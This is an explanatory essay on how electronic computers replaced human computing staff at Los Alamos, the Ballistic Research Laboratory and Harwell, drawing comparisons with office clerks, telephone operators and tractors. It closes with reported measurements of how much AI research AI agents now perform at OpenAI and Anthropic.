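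In April Feynman had T-5's human computers race the machines. According to Lewis, the two sides were nearly tied for two days, until the people tired. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017) puts the people ahead on the first day.

The speeds in Nordhaus's list make a tie plausible. An IBM 601 multiplied about 600 times an hour and a Marchant operator about 360 times, so the laboratory's three 601s matched five operators, or one T-5 shift. But the machines, as Feynman put it, "didn't get tired and could work three shifts," and the laboratory gave them the large calculations. Matching them day and night would have taken 30 people working four-hour shifts, more than T-5 had.

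These machines needed many people too. Archer names 20 wartime operators and two supervisors, nearly as many people as T-5 had at its peak, though they may not all have worked there at once. The operators simulated an implosion in small time steps, and for each step they took a deck of cards through about a dozen stages. Human computers also calculated a few values for how each material behaved under pressure, and the machines interpolated between them to fill 1,000 cards. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) reports that people did the calculations at shock waves by hand because the machines could follow only smooth motion.

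It also took a year to learn to use the machines well. Before March 1945 the operators finished less than one simulation a month, and in March they finished none. From April to July they finished 12. Feynman had got permission to tell them what the work was for, and they found ways to run up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so fewer machines sat idle. IBM had delivered better multipliers in November 1944, but they were in use for months before output rose. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from co-invention.

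### Ten more years at the desks

Lewis writes in a later article on Los Alamos's computers that many of the staff left after the war and that machines helped make up for the loss. The laboratory borrowed time on other organizations' machines while it acquired its own. The table's dates come mainly from Lazarus and colleagues.

| Method | Where | Years in use for Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Desk calculators | Los Alamos | 1943 to mid-1950s |
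| IBM punched-card multipliers | Los Alamos | From 1944 |
| ENIAC | Philadelphia, then Aberdeen | At intervals, 1945–52 |
| IBM Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator | New York | 1948 |
| Six Card-Programmed Calculators | Los Alamos | 1949–56 |
| SEAC, a government electronic computer | Washington | 1951 |
| MANIAC | Los Alamos | 1952–57 |
| Two IBM 701s | Los Alamos | 1953–56 |
| Three IBM 704s | Los Alamos | 1956–61 |

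By 1948 Carson Mark, who then led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, had concluded that the laboratory needed its own electronic computer. No suitable machine was for sale, so Nicholas Metropolis and his team built MANIAC, starting from a design already under construction in Princeton. As a result, the laboratory waited four years, until March 1952, for a fully working computer. An implosion calculation that had taken several months with punched cards then took a few days. When IBM had a suitable computer to sell, the 701, Los Alamos moved quickly. It received the first one in April 1953 and was running it 24 hours a day by August.

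About half of the ten people who programmed MANIAC were former human computers. One of them, Mary Tsingou, programmed a vibrating-string simulation that helped start the study of chaos.

The others are harder to trace. Archer finds that people used Marchants extensively for smaller calculations into the early 1950s. Lewis, and separately Lazarus and colleagues, report that hand computing continued until the mid-1950s, but neither source gives a year. The group's name doesn't show who computed by hand, because by December 1946 one physicist was in charge of both the desk calculators and the IBM machines. In November 1947 T-5's leader took delivery of a new punched-card machine, so a later list of T-5 members might include machine operators.

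Set-up costs may explain why small jobs stayed with human computers longest and why they moved to machines when they did. Around the time the first 701 arrived, the laboratory's programmers finished SHACO, a simpler way of writing programs for it. According to Lazarus and colleagues, such a system cut the time for writing and correcting a program by a factor of about 20, though the program then ran 10 to 15 times more slowly than a good one in the machine's own code. In the earlier example, with Grosch's prices and a programming cost of $500, a job needed 12,600 multiplications to be worth programming. If programming costs $25 and machine arithmetic costs 15 times as much as before, a job needs only about 740.

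Scientists at Los Alamos also usually wrote and ran their own programs. When the laboratory began programming classes in 1953, about 80 people outside the computing group were already using its computers. A physicist with a small problem no longer had to hand it to a human computer. The dates are consistent with this having ended hand computing, though Lazarus and colleagues don't say that it did.

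Demand for calculation grew, but this didn't save the jobs of people who worked with desk calculators. The Card-Programmed Calculator took about 15 hours to estimate the energy of a difficult bomb design. The much faster Cray-1 of the 1970s took about as long, because physicists had made the calculation more detailed as machines improved. They also adopted methods that had been too laborious by hand. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, the physicist Herbert Anderson explains that scientists had long known about statistical sampling but seldom used it before they had computers. This extra work required programmers and machine time, and people with desk calculators could have done hardly any of it.

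Lewis warns that enthusiasts for electronic computers wrote most of the early histories, which don't mention hand computing after the IBM machines arrive. A reader who relied on these histories could conclude that human computing at Los Alamos ended in 1944, about ten years before it did.

### ENIAC and the firing tables

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, produced firing tables, which told gunners how to aim in different conditions. Just before the war it had only a handful of civilian human computers, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. They used desk calculators and a differential analyzer, a kind of analogue computer. From 1942 the laboratory hired nearly 100 women to calculate trajectories at the University of Pennsylvania, at a salary of about $1,620 a year, according to *December 1945*, from the American Physical Society's history column.

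Calculating one trajectory by hand took 40 hours and cost about $32 in wages. Nordhaus lists ENIAC as about 8,700 times as fast as a Marchant operator, which would reduce the 40 hours to about 17 seconds. At $51 an hour, the machine time would cost about 24 cents. The 17-second estimate is consistent with ENIAC's public demonstration in February 1946, when it calculated a trajectory in less time than the shell would take to land. The New York Times reported that the machine's two hours of work would have kept "100 trained men" busy for a year, although the people who did this work were mostly women. That would make ENIAC about 100,000 times as fast as one person, which is probably an exaggeration.

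According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Army wanted ENIAC to replace its human computers, but the war ended before the machine had calculated any trajectories. The Army agreed to pay for it in 1943, and engineers finished building it in the summer of 1945. Its first problem, on 10 December 1945, was a secret calculation for Los Alamos. Los Alamos had obtained its own machines within months by buying ones that IBM already made, while the Army had to wait for engineers to invent ENIAC.

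The Army chose six of its human computers to program ENIAC: Frances Bilas, Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Kathleen McNulty, Betty Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. At first they lacked the security clearance to see it and had to work from diagrams. They divided the equations for a trajectory into small steps, much as they would for a desk calculation, then worked out which cables and switches would make different parts of the machine carry out the steps at the same time. They hadn't finished the trajectory program when the war ended, and they first saw ENIAC in November.

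Once a program was written, people still had to set it up on ENIAC, originally by plugging cables in and out, which took about a day. ENIAC's users later devised a way to enter a program by setting switches, which they expected to take about an hour, though the machine would then calculate only a sixth as fast. Even on the world's fastest calculator, giving up most of the speed for a shorter set-up could make sense. If a day means eight working hours and a trajectory takes 17 seconds at full speed, using switches finishes sooner for any job of up to about 300 trajectories.

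Demand for computing at Aberdeen grew faster than the machines could meet it. The U.S. Army's 1961 history of its computers describes more than 100 active problems in the mid-1950s. ENIAC's successors, EDVAC and ORDVAC, could not handle them all, even though each ran 168 hours a week. ENIAC could not keep up with the newer machines, and the laboratory stopped using it after 2 October 1955.

The six programmers belonged to a group of nearly 100. Jennings went on to program BINAC and UNIVAC I, and Snyder worked in computing until the 1980s. Their managers classed programming as "subprofessional", the same grade that Langley gave its human computers. It is less clear what happened to the other 90 or so. Many would probably have left when the war ended even without ENIAC, as the temporary clerks at Sadler's office did.

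### A slow machine at Harwell

Harwell, Britain's atomic energy research establishment, took a cheaper approach. Jack Howlett took charge of its computing section in 1948, according to the obituary *Jack Howlett*, and the section soon served the whole establishment instead of one division. By 1950 its staff were spending more and more time on simple, repetitive calculations. Cooke-Yarborough wrote in *The Harwell Computer* (1953) that this work bored people into making mistakes and kept them from problems that needed more thought.

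Harwell's electronics engineers, including Cooke-Yarborough, could spare little effort for a computer, so they built one from parts they knew well. Telephone relays controlled it, and Dekatrons, gas-filled tubes that each held one decimal digit, stored the numbers. The computer first worked in April 1951, just over a year after the project began, and the computing group took it over in May 1952.

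The machine took up to 15 seconds to do a multiplication, about as long as a person with a desk calculator. Its designers, Barnes, Cooke-Yarborough and Thomas, wrote in *An Electronic Digital Computor Using Cold Cathode Counting Tubes for Storage* (1951) that they meant it to do the work of "a few operators" on routine jobs. Cooke-Yarborough thought a computer this slow was worth having only if it could run unattended for long periods.

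The machine could run unattended, up to a point. From May 1952 to February 1953 it ran for an average of 80 hours a week. When the staff left it on overnight, it was still working the next morning 56 per cent of the time, and when they left it on over a whole weekend, 35 per cent of the time. After an error it went back a few steps, restarted the calculation or moved on to the next problem, and it shut down only after three failures. Maintenance took a small part of one man's time. For one week the machine was in working order but sat idle because nobody had a program ready.

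How many people the Harwell machine could replace depends on how much an operator did in a day. In 80 hours, the machine could do 18,000 multiplications, at 16 seconds each including the time to read the instruction. An operator who multiplied 360 times an hour without stopping would do 14,400 in a 40-hour week. But *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a sales text for a Ferranti computer, put an operator's output at about 500 ten-digit multiplications a day, or 2,500 in a five-day week. So the Harwell machine did the work of somewhere between one and seven operators. Ferranti had a reason to choose a low figure, but operators did spend much of the day copying and checking.

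Harwell also has a story of a race, in which the mathematician Bart Fossey worked on the same problem as the computer in 1952, using a desk calculator. In the popular version, he kept up for half an hour before giving up exhausted. Fossey corrected this in 2012, when engineers restarted the restored computer. He had been checking its results for rounding errors and stopped after ten minutes because he was satisfied, the Computer History Museum reports. His boss later embellished the tale. Fossey and the machine worked at about the same speed for those ten minutes, which supports what the designers wrote about its speed but doesn't show how long a person could keep up.

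The Computer Conservation Society records that the machine ran at Harwell until 1956, while The National Museum of Computing says it was obsolete there by 1957. A college in Wolverhampton then used it for teaching. Harwell bought a much faster Ferranti Mercury in 1958. None of these accounts shows when Harwell's staff stopped using desk calculators.

### The four dates

| Organization and machine | First working machine | Machine work cheaper | Routine use | End of the human staff |
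|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, punched cards | April 1944 | Unclear, since the laboratory bought them for speed | 1944 for implosion | Staff remained for other work |
| Los Alamos, electronic computers | December 1945, on ENIAC | 1946–53 | 1952–53, on its own machines | Mid-1950s |
| Ballistic Research Laboratory, ENIAC | December 1945 | 1946 | Probably by 1948 | Unknown |
| Harwell, relay and Dekatron machine | April 1951 | Unclear | May 1952 | Unknown |

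Los Alamos added machines much faster than it gave up desk calculation. It had its first punched-card machines six months after Mitchell suggested them, but hand computing ended about 11 years after they arrived. Los Alamos stopped calculating by hand between about two and nine years after electronic calculation became cheaper, while the equivalent lag at Langley was at least 17 years. The lags differ partly because Langley's is measured to the end of a job title rather than the end of hand calculation. Los Alamos also had only 20 to 30 people to move to other work, while Langley had trained hundreds.

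## Workforce statistics: offices, telephone exchanges and farms

The case histories may not be typical, because they come from organizations whose memoirs, memos and machine lists happened to survive. Other researchers have counted whole workforces before and after a machine was introduced. They studied clerks, telephone operators and farmers, not human computers, but they could measure how many people lost their jobs and how long an ordinary employer took to adopt the machine.

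### Twenty offices that installed computers

The US Labor Department's *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) covers 20 offices that had been running a large computer for at least a year by mid-1957. These offices belonged to more than half of the companies then using such computers for large-scale clerical work. Each system cost over $1 million to buy or over $25,000 a month to rent.

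On average, nearly three years passed between an office's first study of computers and the normal operation of one. Deciding whether a computer would pay took about 16 months, and waiting for delivery took about 15. During the wait, the office wrote its first programs and trained staff. The quickest company took 17 months in all, and two companies took five years. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958) reports that most companies also kept clerks doing some or all of the same work as the new computer for several months, and sometimes for a year or more.

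A replacement lag of three or four years is therefore normal even for an organization that starts planning as soon as a machine is worth buying. Langley's lag of at least 17 years needs further explanation.

Weinberg traced 2,808 people whose units handed work to the computer, from six months before installation to a year after it.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53% |
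| New position in the same unit | 552 | 20% |
| Transfer to the computer unit | 52 | 2% |
| Transfer to another unit | 279 | 10% |
| Resignation | 328 | 12% |
| Retirement, death, leave or discharge | 90 | 3% |
| Layoff | 9 | 0.3% |

The units shrank by about a quarter, but only nine people were laid off. Managers left vacancies open, scheduled overtime or hired temporary staff, often married women, until they could move permanent employees into the vacant jobs. In one company, some departments took people they didn't particularly need because the president had promised not to lay anyone off.

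The workers most like human computers were 492 people in "computing and statistical" jobs. Nearly three quarters of them were still doing the same type of work a year after the computer arrived. Offices moved tasks to the computer one at a time, so a year was too short to show how many of these jobs would eventually disappear.

Layoffs were also low partly because business was growing from 1955 to 1957. Weinberg didn't know whether enough people would have resigned during a recession to avoid layoffs. When one company's business contracted in late 1958, it laid off some people whose work the computer now did. Weinberg also had no comparison group of similar offices without computers.

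The biggest limitation of the Labor Department studies as evidence about human computers is their choice of offices. All but one of the 20 offices Weinberg studied already used punched-card machines, and he excluded firms that used computers only for science or engineering. Paschell and Willis wrote little about scientific computing because it employed few clerks. The studies show how large employers managed the change from one kind of machine to another, but they don't cover laboratories like Langley.

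### Who got the new jobs

The 20 offices employed 915 people to plan, program and run their computers. More than 80 per cent already worked for the companies, but only 52 people came from the units that lost work to the computers. The typical programmer or planner was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education and experience in accounting or office procedures. Paschell and Willis found that many employers knew women could program but didn't want to pay to train them, because many women left when they married or had children.

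Some human computers at laboratories such as Langley and Los Alamos became programmers. They were used to working through long calculations, whereas most of the clerks in Weinberg's study did routine filing, record-keeping or machine operation. The case histories may therefore overstate how often people whose work was automated moved into programming.

In Britain, the government's decisions about who should do computer work may have slowed computerization. *Compiling Inequalities* (Hicks, 2009) studies the civil service and nationalized industries from 1940 to 1979. Women did most of the computing work at first, but officials wanted young men and managers to control it. According to Hicks, this led the government to centralize computing too much and to lose skilled workers, who were already scarce. By the 1970s, its computing projects had produced disappointing results.

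This would be friction rather than rational delay, because the government passed over people who already knew the machines. But Hicks also lists other causes, including American competition and officials' misjudgement of what the public sector needed. With only one government to study, it is hard to separate these causes or to say how many years of delay each one caused. The argument is more useful as a warning that an organization can own computers and still lack staff because of its own rules about who may use them.

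### Why clerical employment kept growing

American clerical employment grew for decades after offices began buying machines. Clerks were one in 20 workers in 1910, one in ten in 1940, one in eight in 1950 and one in seven in 1958, according to Paschell and Willis. By the end of 1979 they made up 18 per cent, according to Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*.

The number of clerks rose from 9.6 million in early 1960 to 18 million in 1979. Total employment grew by about half over the same period, which accounts for a little over half of the increase. The rest came from clerks' growing share of employment.

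One reason is that the first computers affected very few people. The units in Weinberg's study had about 5 per cent of their offices' staff, so shrinking them by a quarter removed only a little over 1 per cent of office jobs, or about 39 per office. Each office also had an average of 46 people in new computer jobs, although some were preparing work that the machine would take over later.

There were also few computers. Paschell and Willis estimated that about 200 large systems were in place by early 1958. If each had removed 39 clerical jobs, the total would have been about 7,800, or less than 0.1 per cent of the country's clerks.

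Arithmetic was only a small part of office work. Paschell and Willis cite a government office where a large computer could do in half an hour what would take one person a year with a desk calculator, making it about 4,000 times as fast. But the computer could not answer a telephone, take dictation or deal with a complaint. Computers therefore affected secretaries, receptionists and claims clerks the least of all office workers.

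Managers also asked for more information as it became cheaper, an example of the demand response. Eight of Weinberg's offices began producing 18 new reports between them, such as a weekly report on how efficiently a factory did each job. Most offices ranked saving clerical labour as their main aim, by which they meant getting more work from the same staff.

Staff numbers grew by 7 per cent from 1953 to 1957 in the 17 offices with available figures, compared with 15 per cent for clerical workers nationally. The first computer applications removed only about 1 per cent of jobs, so most of the gap must have come from later applications or from other differences between these companies and the rest of the economy.

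The clerical share of employment stopped rising around 1980, probably in part because word processors and personal computers were changing typing and secretarial work. Totals this large can show when automation became important across the economy, but not what happened to human computers. If Langley had dismissed 400 people on one day in 1960, the number of American clerks would have fallen by only 0.004 per cent.

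### Why AT&T needed until 1978

Telephone operators are a better comparison in one respect, because a machine took over one clearly defined task. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could connect calls without an operator. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first mechanical switch in 1919 and replaced its last local switchboard in 1978.

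In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why AT&T took so long to automate when it had plenty of money, made its own equipment and knew about the invention. They used company archives to study the delay before 1919 and data on cities to study the slow spread afterward.

AT&T's early trials of mechanical switching brought no real savings or improvement in service. The company's managers also valued the flexibility and personal attention operators could offer, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. AT&T's engineers didn't begin to recommend mechanical switching until 1917, and then only for large cities. Most of the first 30 years therefore passed before the machine was good enough for the replacement lag to begin.

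AT&T also had to change much else. Operators wrote the tickets for bills, helped callers who didn't know a number and reported faults. Callers gave operators the name of an exchange, such as "Main", which they couldn't enter on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T printed letters next to the numbers. It also had to replace telephones and directories, teach customers to dial and ask regulators to approve new prices.

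Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why changing one task alone might not pay. Suppose that each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with the switching of calls. The cost of one activity is

cost = 1 − (a/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − b, if both tasks use the same method

In this example, a is the saving from automating both tasks, and b is the benefit of having them work the same way. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the company saves 0.10 but loses 0.15. Automating both tasks lowers it to 0.65, but the company must also pay to redesign billing.

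The model explains how a useful machine could raise costs at first, but Feigenbaum and Gross don't measure b. Their evidence for b comes from company documents and changes in staff. For example, after a city switched to dialling, its telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. This shows that work was reorganized around the machine, but not how many years the reorganization took.

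Their evidence for the slow spread of dialling after 1919 is stronger because it comes from comparing thousands of cities. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dialling, added a list from AT&T's archives, and matched the dates to census data. City size predicted the switch far better than anything else they tested.

| Rank of city by population in 1910 | Share at least partly mechanized by 1940 |
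|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All smaller cities in the sample | 7% |

Large cities had more to gain because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of subscribers. With N subscribers,

possible connections = N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. In the bigger network, operators had to learn more positions on the switchboard and often pass a call from one to another. The machine became worthwhile in small towns only after it improved or the towns grew. In many towns, it probably became cheaper than operators only decades after 1919, so AT&T's 59 years from first to last exchange should not be counted as one long delay in replacing them.

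Managers' choices mattered too. Lawrence and Lowell in Massachusetts were similar manufacturing towns ten miles apart, yet Lawrence switched to automatic exchanges in 1924 and Lowell in 1939. Their costs are unlikely to have differed enough to explain the 15-year gap, so one of the towns probably switched too early or too late. Regulation and the lack of competition may also have affected AT&T's pace, but in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the change from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one took 64 years and 79 years respectively.

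A computing office depended less on other departments than a switchboard did. An engineer who got the right numbers didn't need to know whether a person or a machine had calculated them, so laboratories should have had less to redesign than AT&T. The effect of size probably applies better to computing offices, because small offices had the same problem as small towns.

### What happened to the operators

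Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the same dates in *Answering the Call of Automation* to study the people affected. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't, before and after each switch. These smaller cities usually converted all their telephones at once, after two or three years of preparation.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a switch. For operators of all ages the fall was nearly 50 per cent, because companies still needed experienced staff for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Nationally, however, the number of operators kept rising through the 1920s:

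| Year | Telephones with dials in AT&T's system | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Very few | 134,600 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 60% | 152,700 | 41,200 |

The United States had more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920, even though machines served most of AT&T's telephones by 1940. Demand for calls had grown, and hotels, hospitals and large firms had hired operators for their own switchboards. The job still declined sharply in particular cities, which the national totals don't show.

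Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, whose pay was similar, or worked in restaurants, where it was lower. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when employers had less use for extra workers.

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled by genealogists to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators in cities that switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs.

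The same could have happened to human computers. Langley's 1958 memo lists the new posts of ten women but omits those who had already left, and histories of ENIAC follow six programmers out of a group of nearly 100. People who stayed with their employer or became programmers are easier to find in the employer's records, so case histories probably make the change look easier on workers than it was.

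Turnover also affects how long a staff lasts. AT&T recorded operator turnover of up to 40 per cent a year. If an employer with that turnover stopped hiring and everyone was equally likely to leave, 22 per cent of the staff would remain after three years. With turnover of 5 per cent, 42 per cent would remain after 17 years. Langley's rate is unknown, but some of its human computers stayed for decades, so part of its long lag may reflect a policy of letting people keep their jobs.

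### Tractors and the price of labour

Farm tractors also spread slowly, from around 1910 to 1960, and historians often cited them as a case of farmers failing to adopt a better machine. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014) challenged this view in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* with a model in which farmers know everything relevant and can buy a tractor whenever it pays. With measured wages, prices and improvements in tractor quality as inputs, the model predicted nearly the same slow spread that had occurred.

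Horses needed more labour than tractors, so the choice depended on wages:

break-even wage = extra yearly cost of the tractor ÷ hours of labour saved

If a tractor costs $200 a year more than horses and saves 800 hours of labour, it is worth buying once the wage exceeds 25 cents an hour. If a better model saves 1,000 hours at the same cost, the threshold falls to 20 cents. Early tractors were poor and farm labour was cheap, so many farmers were right to keep their horses. As tractors improved and wages rose, keeping horses became too expensive.

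A good fit shows that we can explain the overall pace of adoption without assuming that farmers were badly informed or short of credit, although some may have been.

This explanation applies only partly to human computers. By 1953 machine multiplication was so cheap that no plausible change in wages would have made people cheaper for large calculations. But low pay did matter for small ones. Langley paid a junior computer 55 per cent of a junior engineer's salary. If it had paid both the same, the smallest calculation worth programming would have been little more than half as large.

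### One occupation out of 270

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the broadest of these studies, Boston University economist James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the 270 or so occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology had replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

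The finding is good evidence that machines usually take over some of an occupation's tasks without ending it. But an occupation counts as surviving even if it loses most of its members. Telephone operators survived by this measure, although automation had removed at least half of the young operators' jobs in the cities that adopted it. The count also begins in 1950, so it leaves out occupations that machines had already ended. It doesn't show whether people who lost their jobs found equally good ones.

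The census had a category for telephone operators but none for human computers, so it would have counted human computers under broader headings for clerks, machine operators or mathematicians. Those headings survived, so the disappearance of human computing could not change Bessen's result. Other small, specialized occupations could also have vanished without affecting it.

The original census forms could fill part of this gap, because they record each person's job in words. A researcher could search them for people who gave their job as "computer" and trace them as Feigenbaum and Gross traced telephone operators. But the US government keeps census records that name individuals closed for 72 years. The 1950 forms became public in 2022. The 1960 forms, which would be the first to show where human computers went after laboratories bought electronic machines, will not open until 2032.

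## Tests and workplace records: how much AI research AI now does

Historians rely on memos and memoirs to work out what human computers did. For AI research, two leading companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish figures on the work their researchers hand to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that can write and run code, read the results and continue for hours without new instructions. Outside groups have also tested how well these companies' models do research.

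### The tasks in an AI researcher's job

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work ("R&D" means research and development). Their tasks fell into six areas. Two of these were communicating with colleagues and studying other people's research. The other four make up the experimental work itself:

| Area | Typical tasks | Demands on the researcher |
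|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction, planning experiments in detail | Choosing a direction takes little time, but the whole project depends on it |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first version of the code, making it efficient, finding and fixing errors | Writing code often takes a lot of time |
| Running experiments | Spreading the training of a model over many computers, watching for faults | Watching is repetitive and takes a lot of time |
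| Analysing results | Deciding whether the results support the hypothesis and why the model behaved as it did | Requires careful reasoning about unfamiliar situations |

Prony gave the choice of formulas, the planning and the arithmetic to different people, but an AI researcher often does several of the tasks in the table. An agent that writes code therefore takes over part of many jobs rather than all of a few.

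Epoch AI, the research group that published Owen's interviews, has since made a longer list of more than sixty tasks. Its staff used their own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. OpenAI now uses the list's six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) to classify what its agents do.

### Tests with answers a computer can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known test. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time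 horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour time horizon implies a much higher success rate on short tasks. If success falls with length along the curve that David used for the sizes of farms, in its simplest form, then

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

A model with a 27-hour time horizon would complete 90 per cent of three-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 81-hour tasks. The real success rate may fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer, but the best models should rarely fail at work of this kind that takes a person a morning.

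Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, but they do worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, and no computer can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

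### Tests on real projects

METR also tried agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 86 seconds in March 2026, and METR started its agents from that record. It spent up to $10,000 on each run, including the computing time for experiments. When METR measured the results again, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 per cent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Two older models had made no real progress, although the first measurements had suggested some.

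METR estimated, mainly from interviews with two contributors, that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in pay, for each 1 per cent improvement. On that basis, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to about $2,300, while people did better with larger budgets. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, and if people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, both limits would fall below $200. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas, but they mostly adjusted settings. These results cover a single task, and the companies that made the two models have since released stronger ones.

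In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, because agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail both one time in four. The original researchers may also have preferred their own approach, but they could notice weaknesses that an automatic score would not reflect. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two case studies, criticizes most existing tests for covering only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

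Even when a computer can check a task, work that passes may not be usable. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, tasks from real software projects. The model passed the maintainers' own tests 38 per cent of the time. But METR reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none ready to use without changes.

These numbers are out of date because current models are far stronger, and the gap between passing a test and producing acceptable work may have narrowed. A success rate based only on automatic scoring could still be too high, because work that passes the test may not be acceptable.

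People outside OpenAI and Anthropic chose all of these tasks. The two companies' records show how well agents do work that the companies' researchers need done.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI published two accounts of its researchers' use of agents in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. The November account estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures for two lengths of task:

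| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's test would suggest. Agents at OpenAI completed slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work was probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. One possible reason is that METR writes complete instructions, while a researcher may leave out things a colleague would know. The hours may also not be comparable, because a researcher who knows the company's code can finish in three hours a task that might take METR's testers, who are new to it, much longer.

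Better models are only part of the reason for the rise since March. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, and that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Similarly, the punched-card operators at Los Alamos finished far more simulations once they had learned to run several at once. The rates cover only delegated tasks, so a 46 per cent success rate doesn't mean that agents do 46 per cent of OpenAI's research.

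Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, compared with about $600 in mid-August.

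Adoption was quick once it began. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's staff still mainly used ChatGPT for the first few months after it released Codex, its coding agent. Before June 2026, the research organization's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and in October they averaged 5.7 a day per researcher. In the terms used for computing staffs, routine use at OpenAI therefore began in about the first half of 2026. Running time doesn't measure output, however, because an agent can run all day on a task and still fail.

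Researchers still do most of the planning. In the September account, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote, while technical help and monitoring runs had grown quickly since January. Researchers interviewed for the November account complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to come up with better ideas than AI.

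Agents also needed help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September account, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success for that account and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the omitted tasks failed more often than the rest, the reported success rates are too high.

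### Anthropic's records and an outside check

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, weighting each task by the time it would take a person. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. For example, Claude might find the fault in a broken data pipeline, repair it and test it, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness if models tend to prefer their own output.

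Anthropic's 26 per cent is an estimated share of all its research and development work, while OpenAI's 46 per cent is an estimated success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating more and more of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

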